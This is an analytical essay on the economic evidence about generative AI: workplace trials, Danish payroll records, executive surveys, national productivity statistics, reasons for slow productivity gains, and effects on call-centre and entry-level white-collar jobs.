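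Lasting effects are difficult to study because companies rarely want to withhold a useful tool from half their staff for long. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) reports on an Alibaba trial of an agent that answered customers while a worker supervised it. The trial involved 647 workers and more than 680,000 chats, but it lasted only 17 days in August 2024. Alibaba gave the agent to all its workers the next day, which left no control group for measuring effects after a few months.

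Workers may get better at using AI over time, or they may forget how to work without it. When a technical fault stopped the assistant, the support workers still did better than they had before they first used it, so they seem to have learned from its suggestions. That is encouraging for employers, although workers who hand whole tasks to an agent may learn less than those who only read suggestions.

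The best support workers' reliance on the assistant could also make it worse in the long run. They followed its suggestions more and more, although this slightly lowered the quality of their chats. The supplier had trained the model on what such workers wrote, so if they contribute fewer ideas of their own, later versions will have fewer new ideas to learn from.

Experiments that time people on a list of tasks cannot measure the value of work that nobody would otherwise have done. Suppose a small shop uses an AI agent to translate its website into Spanish. The shop would never have paid a translator, so the agent saves no labor, but the translation may bring in customers from Mexico. If the agent does this well, a trial based on the shop's usual tasks will understate the agent's value.

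Even a perfect measure of time saved would not be enough to work out what a buyer should pay. A 15 per cent gain in output is worth 60 cents an hour if a support worker costs $4 an hour, and $3 if she costs $20. The price also depends on competition between sellers. To learn how much employers would buy at different prices, researchers would have to vary the price at random, which none of these trials did.

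A company could learn more from its own trial than from results at other firms. It could give AI to a random half of a department and compare what each half gets done. In the Microsoft trial, workers with Copilot used it in 6 per cent of weeks at one firm and 75 per cent at another. Dillon and colleagues found that a worker's employer predicted her use of Copilot better than the time she spent on email, meetings and documents.

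## What company records and national statistics show about productivity

If AI saves workers time, their employers should eventually produce more with the same staff, or the same amount with fewer people. Economists measure this as labour productivity, or output per hour of work. So far, payroll records, surveys of executives and national statistics show much smaller effects than the experiments on individual workers did, and often none.

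### Danish payroll records

Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed workers in Denmark in 11 occupations that chatbots were likely to affect early, including accountants, teachers, journalists and software developers. About 25,000 people at 7,000 workplaces answered in late 2024, and the researchers linked their answers to official monthly records of earnings and hours.

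Chatbot users may have earned more than other workers to begin with, so Humlum and Vestergaard compared how much each group's pay changed, a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose chatbot users' monthly pay rose from $4,000 before ChatGPT to $4,300 two years later, while similar non-users' pay rose from $3,800 to $4,100. Both groups gained $300, so chatbots seem to have added nothing to users' pay.

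Two years after ChatGPT's launch, chatbot users' earnings and hours had changed no differently from those of non-users, and the data rule out an average effect of more than 2 per cent. The result was the same for daily users and for those who reported large benefits.

An earlier version of the study estimated that users saved an average of about 3 per cent of their working time, or a little over an hour in a 40-hour week. If employers had passed on a third of that saving in higher wages, pay would have risen by about 1 per cent, and the results do not rule out a rise of that size.

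The study is weaker evidence about productivity than about pay. It had company accounts only up to 2022, so it could not measure output or profit. An accountant who saves an hour a week might prepare more tax returns for the same salary, and pay data would miss the gain because her employer would keep the extra fees. Most users (85 per cent) said they spent at least some of the saved time on other tasks, and fewer than 10 per cent said they took more breaks.

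Employers that adopt a technology early are often better run, which can make the technology look more useful than it is. In Denmark, more productive firms were slightly more likely to encourage their staff to use chatbots. But firms' recorded characteristics explained only 1.3 per cent of the variation in encouragement within occupations, and before ChatGPT, employment and pay had followed similar paths at workplaces that later chose different chatbot policies. Differences in management that the registers don't record could still affect the results. But better management would tend to exaggerate the benefits of AI, so it is unlikely to explain why the Danish data show none.

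The records also end in December 2024, two months before Anthropic previewed Claude Code, so they show how chatbots affected pay in their first two years but little about the effects of agents.

### What executives report

Executives see both their firms' sales and their payrolls, so they can judge sales per employee. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. About 69 per cent of the firms used some kind of AI, but 89 per cent of executives said AI had not changed their firm's sales per employee over the previous three years.

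The average reported gain was 0.29 per cent over the three years. That number is rough because executives chose from five categories. The researchers counted any rise of less than 5 per cent as 2.5 per cent and any larger rise as 7.5 per cent. An executive who thought AI had raised productivity by 0.5 per cent had to choose between "no impact" and a category counted as 2.5 per cent.

More productive firms were more likely to use AI in this survey, as were British firms whose productivity grew faster in 2025. Anyone who compared users with non-users might therefore mistake the effects of good management for those of AI. Yotzov and colleagues avoided this problem by asking each executive about AI's effect on their own firm. But to answer accurately, executives must judge what would have happened without AI, and the programmers in METR's study misjudged this for their own work.

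The same executives expected AI to raise productivity by an average of 1.4 per cent over the next three years, about five times the gain they had seen so far. American executives expected 2.3 per cent. These panels have forecast their own sales and employment well in the past, which is a reason to take their AI forecasts seriously, but they have far fewer years of experience with AI than with sales. Also, 60 per cent of firms expected AI to have no effect on productivity.

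Leaders of large American companies sound much more positive. In a 2025 survey summarised in Wharton's *GenAI in the Enterprise*, more than 70 per cent said they measured the return on generative AI, and three in four of those reported a positive one. Some had presumably approved the spending themselves, which may have made their assessments too favourable.

Both surveys could nevertheless be right. Suppose a company buys AI seats for 1,000 workers at $30 each a month, or $360,000 a year, and gets $720,000 of useful work in return, double what it spent. If each worker costs $120,000 a year, that work is worth only 0.6 per cent of the company's labour costs. Its finance director could truthfully report both an excellent return on AI and no noticeable effect on productivity.

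### The claim that 95 per cent got nothing

*The GenAI Divide* (Challapally, Pease and colleagues, 2025) gave a gloomier figure, which reached far more people. It reported that 95 per cent of organisations were getting "zero return" from generative AI, despite $30 billion to $40 billion of spending. The report was produced with NANDA, an MIT project that develops infrastructure for AI agents. Fortune ran the headline *An MIT report that 95% of AI pilots fail spooked investors* (2025), and the podcaster Rob Wiblin thinks the claim helped trigger a fall in technology shares.

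Between January and June 2025, the researchers interviewed people at 52 organisations, surveyed 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences and reviewed more than 300 public AI projects. They asked separately about general-purpose chatbots and AI tools built for a particular task.

| Share of organisations that | General-purpose chatbots | Task-specific tools |
|---|---|---|
| Investigated them | 80% | 60% |
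| Ran a pilot | 50% | 20% |
| Successfully implemented them | 40% | 5% |

MIT NANDA's figure of 95 per cent of organisations getting zero return includes the 80 per cent that never piloted a task-specific tool, as 80,000 Hours pointed out. Many journalists reported that 95 per cent of pilots had failed, but the study's table implies 75 per cent, because a quarter of the organisations that ran a pilot succeeded. The table also shows 40 per cent of organisations successfully using general-purpose chatbots, which is hard to reconcile with zero return for 95 per cent. Futuriom's *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study* (2025) describes that 40 per cent as a decent result.

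Futuriom also complained that the chart does not give sample sizes. If the figures come from the 52 organisations, 5 per cent is about three of them. Even if those 52 had been chosen at random, the true share could have been from about 1 to 16 per cent. But the sample included only organisations that had agreed to talk about their AI projects, and the researchers warned that this could bias the results in either direction.

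The report defines success in two ways. Next to the chart, a tool is successful if users or executives have noticed a "marked and sustained" effect on productivity or profit. In the appendix, it must be in use beyond the pilot stage with measurable results, and the researchers looked at returns six months after the pilot. A tool that saves each nurse five minutes a day could have measurable results without a marked effect, and so meet only the appendix's definition.

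Elsewhere, Challapally and colleagues write that about 67 per cent of tools developed with outside partners reached deployment, compared with 33 per cent of those companies built themselves. The average of these two rates can't be below 33 per cent, so they must be based on a looser definition of success or a different set of projects than the 25 per cent figure.

BigDATAwire raised concerns about the report's strict definition and a possible conflict of interest. The report attributes most failures to tools that do not learn or remember, and recommends agents that do, along with frameworks such as NANDA. The researchers therefore had a reason to favor this diagnosis, though it may still be right.

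The finding about personal accounts has more support from other evidence. Only 40 per cent of the companies had bought an official subscription to a language model, yet more than 90 per cent had workers who regularly used personal AI tools for their jobs. If both figures cover the same companies, at least half had bought no subscription but had workers using their own tools. A company counts even if only one worker in thousands did this, so the 90 per cent figure is a poor guide to how many employees used personal tools.

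Studies of official AI projects can also miss gains from employees' personal use of AI. One corporate lawyer's firm had paid $50,000 for a contract analysis tool, but she kept using ChatGPT for drafting because it gave her better results. If her drafts improve, the firm benefits from a $20 subscription, but such a study would count only the disappointing results of the $50,000 tool.

The 95 per cent figure supports only the narrower claim that, in the first half of 2025, few companies in a small and unrepresentative sample had a task-specific AI tool that someone there credited with a large and lasting effect. This roughly fits what Yotzov and colleagues found in a much better sample, but it does not show that the other companies got nothing.

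### What the American figures can show

Output per hour in American nonfarm businesses was 2.4 per cent higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). Output grew by 2.6 per cent and hours worked by 0.2 per cent. *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, which the Bureau published in November, gave a first estimate of 2.1 per cent for the productivity gain.

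Productivity growth of 2.4 per cent is well above the average of 1.5 per cent a year between 2007 and 2019, but only slightly above the average of 2.2 per cent since 1947. It is also close to the 2.3 per cent average since the end of 2019, a period that includes three years before ChatGPT.

We can estimate how much of this AI could explain. About 45 per cent of American workers use generative AI for their jobs. If each of them saves 3 per cent of their time, as in Denmark, and all of that time becomes output, the country produces about 1.4 per cent more per hour than it would without AI. That is about 0.4 percentage points a year over the nearly four years since ChatGPT's launch. If only a quarter of the saved time becomes output, the gain is 0.1 points a year.

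The Bureau of Labor Statistics' estimate of productivity growth for the third quarter changed by 0.3 points in a month. In March 2026 the Bureau also raised its estimate of average growth since 2019 from 2.0 to 2.2 per cent, mostly because it had overestimated how many hours people worked. Revisions of this size could easily hide an AI effect of 0.1 points a year.

Business spending on AI is also small relative to the economy. Enterprise customers paid OpenAI and Anthropic roughly $20 billion in the third quarter, an annual rate of about $80 billion. Even if all those customers were American and each dollar they spent produced two dollars of extra output, the spending would add only about half a per cent to an economy of more than $30 trillion. Spending can therefore grow very fast for years before it has much effect on national productivity.

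The figures also don't show what would have happened without AI. Productivity growth might have fallen back to the 1.5 per cent of the 2010s, or it might have been 2.4 per cent anyway. Productivity also rises when companies give workers more equipment, or when a busy period lets them sell more without hiring. Economists try to remove the effect of equipment by calculating total factor productivity, which compares output with capital and labour combined.

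Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, told Yicai in July that total factor productivity did not explain the growth of 2024 and 2025, and that by his calculation it was falling in 2026. Economists at the Federal Reserve also think AI's effect has been small, and in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) they attribute the recent pickup in productivity mostly to causes older than generative AI. Mihov made his calculation, and the Federal Reserve economists did most of their analysis, before the third-quarter figures came out. Those figures showed productivity growing at an annual rate of 4.9 per cent, the fastest since 2020. One quarter is limited evidence, but it weakens Mihov's claim that total factor productivity was falling in 2026.

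The Harvard economist Jason Furman, a former chair of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, gives a slightly higher estimate, telling Yicai that AI might have added half a percentage point to productivity in total since 2019. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, calls the signs of a productivity effect "debatable and not large". He finds AI's effect on demand much clearer, as companies build data centres and shareholders spend some of their gains.

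If AI is already raising productivity, the effect is likely to appear in the information sector, because that sector includes software companies and their programmers. The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) reports that productivity there has grown much faster than usual since generative AI arrived, and much faster than in the economy as a whole. In Britain, executives in information and communications also reported the largest gains so far, at 0.8 per cent.

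This is the most promising sign in the national data, but it may have causes other than AI. Carollo and colleagues note that companies that make AI models now account for a noticeable share of the software industry's output. These companies' sales can raise the industry's productivity even if their customers gain nothing. Mihov thinks technology companies hired too many people during and after the pandemic. If they later let some go and sold as much as before, output per hour would have risen even without AI.

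### Factories built around a steam engine

Big gains for individuals and small ones for firms might just mean that businesses are still early in adopting generative AI. *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), by the economic historian Paul David, makes the best-known case that a new technology can take time to raise productivity. When American factories first bought electric motors, many replaced one steam engine with one large motor and kept the shafts and belts that carried power to every machine. The machines still had to stand where the shafts could reach them.

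Larger gains came when manufacturers gave each machine its own motor. They could then arrange machines in the order the work was done and put up lighter, single-storey buildings. But a company whose old factory still worked well had little reason to replace it at once. Manufacturing productivity did not surge until the 1920s, about forty years after the first power stations opened.

In *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson explain why measured productivity may fall at first. Suppose a company has 100 workers who each produce $100,000 a year, and five of them spend a year connecting AI to its systems and training their colleagues. Sales fall from $10 million to $9.5 million, so productivity seems to drop by 5 per cent. The five workers' improvements to how the company works are valuable, but no one counts them as output.

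Suppose all 100 workers then return to their usual jobs and sell $11 million with the new system. Productivity appears to rise by almost 16 per cent. This overstates the improvement, just as the earlier figure understated it, because part of the $11 million is a return on the previous year's work. On a graph, the fall and later rise look like a J.

Furman uses this idea to divide companies into three groups. Some have become less productive because they pay people to work out how to use AI. Most have not used it on a large scale yet. Perhaps 10 per cent have learned how to use it and gained a lot. If he is right, the average productivity gain could be near zero even with large gains at a few firms.

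Danish workplaces show signs of reorganisation. About a quarter of the new AI-related tasks workers described involved fitting chatbots into the workplace, such as writing rules for their use. Where employers encouraged chatbots, supplied them and trained staff, 93 per cent of workers had used one at work and 19 per cent reported saving more than an hour a day. But wage bills and employment at these workplaces had not changed any differently than at others.

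The dip itself is harder to find. Among the executives who told Yotzov and colleagues that AI had changed productivity, more reported a rise than a fall. Executives might miss a fall of 1 per cent, but they would probably notice a large one across many companies.

If delay is the main explanation for disappointing productivity figures, gains should grow with the time since a company adopted AI, and they should be largest where AI changed how people work. Almost any disappointing figure fits this explanation for a while, so testing it requires a deadline. If companies that reorganised around AI in 2024 have gained no more in productivity by 2029 than similar companies that didn't, delay will be a weak explanation.

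### Queues further along

Even a company that has finished reorganising may gain little if AI speeds up only some of its work. Suppose a laboratory's scientists can think of ten promising experiments a month but run only four. If AI helps them think of twenty, they still run only four, so the laboratory publishes no more results and its backlog grows by sixteen experiments a month instead of six.

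A longer backlog can still help, because a laboratory that picks the best four experiments from twenty should learn more than one that picks the best four from ten.

Similar queues can form in offices. If AI helps five lawyers draft twice as many contracts but one partner has to read them all, clients may wait as long as before. In the Danish survey, 35 per cent of new AI-related tasks involved checking AI's work or making sure people used it properly. Even among teachers who had never used a chatbot, one in ten reported new work because of AI, mostly watching for and responding to students' use of it.

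The two explanations, delay and moving bottlenecks, lead to different predictions. Time alone will not clear a queue at the partner's desk, so the law firm gains only if it hires another partner, lets juniors approve simple contracts or uses AI for some of the checking. If bottlenecks are the main problem, backlogs should grow just before the slowest stage. The companies that gain most should be those that spend money on that stage, because buying more AI licences for people who are already fast would achieve very little.

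Some limits on productivity come from outside the company, such as customer demand. A restaurant that uses AI to plan menus and answer emails still serves only as many meals as customers order, so its sales per employee may not change unless it cuts staff hours. British executives in accommodation and food services expected much smaller productivity gains than executives in information and communications did.

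### Gains that were smaller from the start

Another possibility is that AI helps less than the best-known experiments suggest. Experimenters often chose tasks that suited the technology, while most jobs include many that don't. If AI cuts writing time by 40 per cent, someone who spends a tenth of her working time writing saves only 4 per cent of her time overall.

Economists use much the same arithmetic for a whole country. If AI cuts costs by 15 per cent on tasks that make up 5 per cent of the economy, total productivity rises by about 0.75 per cent. In a more careful calculation of this kind in 2025, Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise American total factor productivity by at most 0.66 per cent over ten years, as Yotzov and colleagues report. In 2023 Briggs and Kodnani had estimated that generative AI could add 1.5 percentage points a year to labour productivity, or about 16 per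 cent over ten years.

The different measures of productivity can't explain such a large gap. The disagreement is mainly about how many tasks AI will do and how much it will save on each. Acemoglu's estimate predates the spread of agents, which can do tasks that chatbots could only help with, so it is probably too low for the models companies now buy.

If the gains from AI are small, more time and better organisation will not increase them much. Companies that have used AI for years would then do only slightly better than similar ones that haven't, and many would cut their spending once they could measure the results. Some have limited their spending, but Anthropic's existing business customers pay about nine times what they did a year ago. It seems unlikely that all of them are mistaken about AI's value, though some of the spending was wasteful.

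Each of the three explanations could be true of different companies. A software firm might gain a great deal, a law firm might be held up waiting for partners to review work, and a restaurant might have little use for AI. Large gains at a few heavy spenders would fit both Anthropic's revenue and the 89 per cent of executives who have noticed no effect.

### Why companies buy before the payoff shows

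Time saved by AI doesn't appear in a company's accounts until employees sell more or the company employs fewer people, even if 500 employees each save an hour a week. By contrast, the saving from using AI to replace a $2 million contract with an outside call centre appears in the next set of accounts. Challapally and colleagues found their clearest savings in cancelled contracts, including $2 million to $10 million a year on outsourced customer service and document processing.

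A purchasing executive at a drug company told researchers that a tool might help her team get equipment to scientists sooner, but she could not show her chief executive any effect on revenue or costs. Many companies favoured sales and marketing, where demonstrations booked and emails answered are easy to count, even though the researchers often found better returns in the back office.

A company may also buy AI to find out whether it works. Suppose a pilot costs $50,000 and has a 5 per cent chance of leading to savings of $2 million. The average saving is $100,000, twice the cost, although 19 in 20 companies that try it will save nothing. Buying AI can therefore be sensible even when most pilots fail, provided that pilots are cheap and companies stop the unsuccessful ones.

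Yotzov and colleagues cite research from 2024 in which investment in AI gave firms more growth options, the economists' term for chances to expand later. Investors seem to value these chances. Yotzov and colleagues also cite research in which companies whose workforces were highly exposed to AI gained about 5 per cent in value relative to others in the two weeks after ChatGPT's release, before any of them could have reported a profit from it.

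Companies keep spending on AI because of what they expect from it. Knowledge at Wharton reported that 88 per cent of leaders in the Wharton survey planned to spend more on AI in the following year. Some may fear that competitors will learn to use it first. One chief information officer told Challapally and colleagues that switching suppliers would become too expensive once his company had trained a system on its own processes. That gives him a reason to choose carefully, but it also gives sellers a reason to hurry him.

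Buying AI to learn from it makes most sense early on. A company may learn from its first pilot where AI helps and what its staff need, but it will learn much less from its fifth pilot of a similar tool. By then, the tool has to save enough money or bring in enough sales to cover its cost.

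## What business-first spending implies for the spread of AI

Four forecasts about AI rest partly on the fact that businesses pay for most of it: executives will decide how AI spreads, households will adopt it later, when it gets cheaper, the best models will go to whoever pays most, and jobs will change sooner than if consumers were the main buyers.

### Executives who buy finished work

In 2024 Thompson predicted that companies would gain most from AI by using it to replace workers, as they had with mainframes. An executive could decide alone to give a job to an AI agent, whereas using Copilot required every employee to change their habits. He expected consultants to carry out these projects over several years. Sellers might also charge for each completed job instead of each user. Salesforce, for example, planned to charge $2 for every call its agents completed, according to Stratechery.

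A call answered by a person costs $2 to $10, according to *Where will call center workers go*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong. A company that handles five million calls a year at $10 each could save $40 million with Salesforce's agents, whether or not its staff liked AI, but a company that already pays a contractor $2 a call would save nothing.

Thompson expected buyers to include the cost of mistakes in this calculation. Suppose the agent mishandles one more call in 100 than a person would, and each extra mistake costs $300 in refunds and lost customers. That adds $3 to the average cost of a call, so the first company would save $25 million instead of $40 million.

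An agent needs access to a customer's orders, payments and past complaints to handle calls well, but many companies keep these records in separate systems. Palantir sells software that combines them, and its chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, told Thompson that everyone claims to have integrated their data, "but it is a complete mess". A team leader can buy software with a credit card but can't integrate a whole company's data, which is another reason Thompson expected adoption to come from the top.

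Coding agents have been the biggest success so far, and they often spread from programmers to their managers. These agents blur Thompson's distinction between tools that help workers and agents that replace them. An agent may work alone for hours, but a programmer usually chooses the task and judges the result.

Executives have pushed AI too. Deloitte gave its staff access to Claude, and Amazon ranked employees by how much AI they used. But both companies needed employees to change how they worked, which Thompson expected to be slow. The Microsoft trial supports him on this point, since one in ten workers with a Copilot licence never used it.

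Replacing people with AI has been difficult even in call centres. The LessWrong essay describes a few well-known companies that laid off their call-centre workers and soon rehired them. It attributes this to the technology, which may improve quickly, but also notes that customers strongly prefer talking to a person. In 2024, Thompson thought agents might need so much supervision that they would cost more than they saved, although OpenAI's o1 made him more hopeful because it could detect a mistake and backtrack.

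Thompson seems to have been right about why office assistants would spread slowly, but wrong about what would succeed first. If companies in 2029 still spend far more on agents that their employees direct than on agents that replace a team's work, adoption will not have come from the top in the way he forecast.

### Households that wait for lower prices

Most homes got computers after offices did, once prices had fallen, and AI might spread the same way. In 2024, Thompson thought AI might take longer than people expected to become as important to consumers as smartphones or social media. He thought full consumer adoption would have to wait for a generation that has never known a world without AI.

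This forecast is hard to reconcile with more than a billion people using ChatGPT every week. OpenAI's revenue from consumers also rose by 20 per cent in the third quarter of 2026. The forecast makes more sense for agents, which cost far more to run than a chatbot.

Companies have started selling to people who want a personal agent. *2026.46* (Thompson and Sharp, 2026), a November 2026 issue of Stratechery's weekly newsletter, carried an advertisement from the payments company Stripe for a digital wallet for agents such as Meta's Muse. The wallet's owner approves what the agent spends, and some purchases come with protection against the agent's mistakes. The advertisement shows that Stripe expects customers, but it doesn't show that Stripe has many. A family has no legal department to get its money back if its agent books a $900 holiday for the wrong week, so the protection addresses a real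 worry.

Households could also get agents before they are willing to pay for them. Meta can cover some of the cost with advertising, and in April Ben Thompson argued in Stratechery that Meta should let anyone download and run Muse. He reasoned that a good free model would force OpenAI and Anthropic to lower their prices, making it harder for them to keep serving consumers and leaving that market to Meta.

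Another way to make AI cheap for consumers is to run the model on the user's phone or laptop. The user has already bought the chip and pays for the electricity, so an app maker could serve another million people at almost no cost, as with earlier iPhone apps.

But phones are slow and have room only for small models. If a phone could read 500 tokens a second and write 20, it would take about 28 seconds to give the advice about the wine stain, which is tolerable, but about an hour and a quarter to do the 50-step agent task. That might be fine for planning a holiday overnight, but a small model is also more likely to make a mistake along the way. A model that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time and never corrects itself completes 50 steps without a mistake 61 per cent of the time. If it gets each step right 97 per cent of the time, that falls to 22 per cent.

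Phones also compete with data centres for memory chips, which are in short supply. Thompson thinks Apple would gain more than any other company if data centre construction slowed, because the shortage should then eventually ease. Scarce computing in data centres would also make it more valuable to run models on phones. If people switched to models on their phones, consumer use could grow a great deal without adding to OpenAI's revenue.

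But households have few tasks for an agent, so cost may not be what limits their use. If the $2.40 task cost 20 cents by 2029 and households still used AI mainly for short questions, that would be good evidence that a lack of tasks, rather than money, had held them back.

### The best models for the highest bidders

In April 2026 Anthropic announced a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, but gave it only to a limited number of organisations. The company said the model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and that it wanted to give defenders time to fix them.

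Thompson thought the danger might be real, but he also saw commercial reasons for the restriction. Anthropic was short of computing capacity for the models it already sold, and flat-fee subscribers would have made the shortage worse. The companies with access could pay much more.

A restricted model is also harder to copy through distillation, in which a developer trains a weaker model on a stronger one's answers. Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. If Anthropic can prevent distillation, open-weight models may improve more slowly, and its customers will have fewer cheap alternatives.

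The Mythos case can't show whether scarcity or safety mattered more, because both were reasons to choose a few large organisations. Anthropic has since sold its expensive Fable 5.1 model to anyone who will pay for the tokens.

In a November essay, *AI on the Ballot*, Thompson argued that computing could stay scarce for political reasons. Opposition to data centres was by far the most common subject of the campaign advertisements he saw in Wisconsin before the midterm elections, and each party accused the other of supporting data centres. Where the results of local measures against data centres were known or clear, voters had approved nearly all of them. Texas, which has more than a quarter of the American data-centre capacity planned by 2030, elected a governor who had promised to halt construction. Her opponent, the sitting governor, had already stopped issuing new permits.

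Thompson wrote in April that an extra answer costs an AI company almost nothing once it has the chips. He now thinks there is a good chance that AI will have "meaningful marginal costs for a long time to come". If so, most people won't get an AI equivalent of the free web services of the 2000s.

He does not claim that the opposition will be permanent, noting that people often oppose the means while demanding the ends, and that demand usually wins. Owners can also add capacity at existing sites. If new chips trebled the number of tokens a data centre produced from the same electricity, refitting it would add as much capacity as building two more with the old chips. American voters also cannot block data centres in China, which has plenty of electricity but lacks the most advanced chips.

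Prices had not started to rise by late 2026, and Anthropic cut some of its prices in the third quarter. But those cuts came before the elections, and a shortage of new sites would take years to have its full effect.

Even without a shortage, a single world price gives poorer countries less access. The table shows what an employer gains if the 50-step agent task saves one hour of work, all of it useful, and nobody has to check the result.

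| Cost of an hour of labour | Gain with Sonnet 5.5 ($2.40) | Gain with Opus 5.5 ($4.80) | Gain with Fable 5.1 ($12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $60 | $57.60 | $55.20 | $48.00 |
| $20 | $17.60 | $15.20 | $8.00 |
| $4 | $1.60 | −$0.80 | −$8.00 |

An employer that pays $60 an hour can choose whichever model does the work best. One that pays $4 gains only by using the cheapest model, and even a little checking would use up the $1.60 gain. Its workers may still be able to do much of what they need with a free chatbot, but the employer has little reason to buy agents unless they do work its staff can't.

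Small firms in rich countries face a milder version of this problem. A bakery can easily afford $20 a month for help with its orders. But some Microsoft engineers each used $2,000 a month on Claude Code, and a software company whose ten engineers did the same would pay $20,000 a month, about as much as two more employees at $60 an hour. Thompson expects that if computing stays scarce, start-ups will suffer because they will have less access to cheap computing, while the large cloud companies will gain because they already have sites they can rebuild.

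Open-weight models could narrow these gaps, because nobody has to pay their developers' profit margins. But running them still takes chips, and a company in Manila that rents chips competes with buyers in California. Thompson thinks Chinese open models cost more to run than the leading American ones, which is a disadvantage when chips are scarce. He also notes that when computing is expensive, customers have more reason to choose the smallest model that can do the job, which is often an open one.

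This forecast would look wrong if American communities were still blocking data centres, yet sellers gave free users capable agents or small firms could run open models as good as the best closed ones. That would mean efficiency had made up for the data centres that weren't built.

### Jobs in companies that buy AI

Companies usually buy AI to earn more or spend less, and wages are often their largest cost. By contrast, someone who asks ChatGPT for a recipe isn't replacing a worker. Thompson wrote in his November essay that the huge investment in AI is hard to explain unless companies expect to replace some workers. In May 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted that AI could eliminate about half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within five years (cited in Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*).

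Consumer use of AI can also lead to job losses, for example when people use a free chatbot instead of a tutor or a tax adviser. Nobody can directly test whether business buying has made the effects on jobs arrive sooner, because there is no way to observe an economy in which consumers paid for most AI. The available evidence is about whether AI has affected jobs at all.

### Call centres

Call centres are an obvious place to look for signs that companies are replacing people with AI. *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, by the workforce data firm Revelio Labs, reported in October 2026 that the number of call-centre workers worldwide was 5.3 per cent below its December 2023 peak. Employment fell year on year in each of the last eight quarters, and in no earlier quarter since 2009.

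Call-centre jobs in rich countries started to decline at about the time AI chatbots spread. In middle-income countries, call-centre jobs had grown in step with other office jobs before ChatGPT, then stalled or declined while the others kept growing. A general slump is therefore an unlikely explanation, but causes that affect only call centres, such as customers using companies' apps instead of phoning, remain possible.

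Few of the workers who leave get better jobs. In the middle-income countries Revelio studied, about 11 per cent of those who moved went into technical support, software and similar work, where median pay was 7 to 13 per cent higher. Half went into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less money.

The Philippines, one of the largest suppliers of such workers, has not followed the global pattern. Contact centres and related businesses there added about 60,000 workers in 2025, bringing the total to 1.68 million, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). The industry's own association supplied the figures, which include back-office work as well as calls, so they may not contradict Revelio's.

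AI might bring call-centre jobs to the Philippines. Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Fortune (2026) that companies can trade labour across borders more easily when AI lowers language barriers. An American company might then close a call centre in Ohio and hire in Manila. The Ohio workers would lose their jobs partly because of AI, even though people would still do the work.

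The Philippine industry has cut its employment target for 2028 from 2.5 million to at most 2.14 million. The economist JC Punongbayan, writing in the Straits Times, treats the cut partly as a correction of an unrealistic plan, though it looks like an effect of AI. The old target needed growth of 9.6 per cent a year, but the whole industry grew by 3.7 per cent in 2025. The new target needs about 4 per cent. American proposals to discourage companies from moving call centres abroad could also reduce hiring in the Philippines, regardless of AI.

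### White-collar hiring

The United States has an estimated 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if the 2005 to 2019 trend had continued, according to a November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a non-profit that helps workers adapt to AI. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports that white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The Burning Glass report found that employers had mostly stopped hiring people rather than laid them off.

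The size of the gap depends heavily on which years are used to set the trend. In *Three Million Missing Jobs*, Gad Levanon, the institute's chief economist, projected forward the 2015 to 2019 growth of a similar group of industries and found a gap twice as large. The longer period used for the other estimate includes the financial crisis, which probably explains part of the difference.

The timing is stronger evidence against blaming AI. Employment in the main white-collar industries peaked in November 2022, according to Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026). ChatGPT came out that month, when hardly any companies had bought generative AI, so something else must have started the decline, even if AI has since prolonged it. The Burning Glass report itself mentions higher interest rates and excessive hiring during the pandemic.

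Data on young workers provide better evidence, because researchers can compare jobs that AI can do with jobs it can't. In an August 2026 update of their paper, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used the payroll company ADP's records on millions of Americans. Among people aged 22 to 25, employment in occupations exposed to AI was 19 per cent lower than it would have been if it had kept pace with employment in less exposed occupations. Experienced workers showed no such gap, and the researchers found no sign of job losses across the economy as a whole.

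The gap had been 16 per cent in data up to September 2025, so it widened as companies bought more AI. In the earlier data, it remained when the researchers left out technology firms and jobs that people could do from home. But Chandar's slides for a July talk, *AI and Labor Market Trends* (2026), describe the findings as "Correlations, not causal". Critics quoted by Fortune (2026) blame interest rates and earlier overhiring. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026) reports that some other studies find a much weaker effect of AI once they account for remote work.

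*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found that new graduates' unemployment did not jump in the summer of 2026 compared with earlier summers, or rise significantly compared with that of older graduates or young people without degrees. AI could still have reduced hiring in exposed jobs, because a graduate who can't get a programming job and sells phones instead is missing from the software industry's payroll but isn't unemployed.

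### What happens at firms that adopt AI

The most direct evidence comes from companies that have adopted AI. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (2026) estimated how AI coding tools changed employment at firms that adopted them. These firms hired fewer early-career workers from outside but did not lose more of their existing staff. Demand shifted towards people with advanced degrees and more experience. Beginners often gain the most from AI on a single task, but a company may still want fewer of them if AI can do the simple work they used to do.

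The study is designed to measure cause and effect within firms, so it is stronger evidence than the payroll gap. But it can't measure the effect on the whole economy, because if a firm with AI takes customers from its rivals, the rivals may cut jobs that the study does not count.

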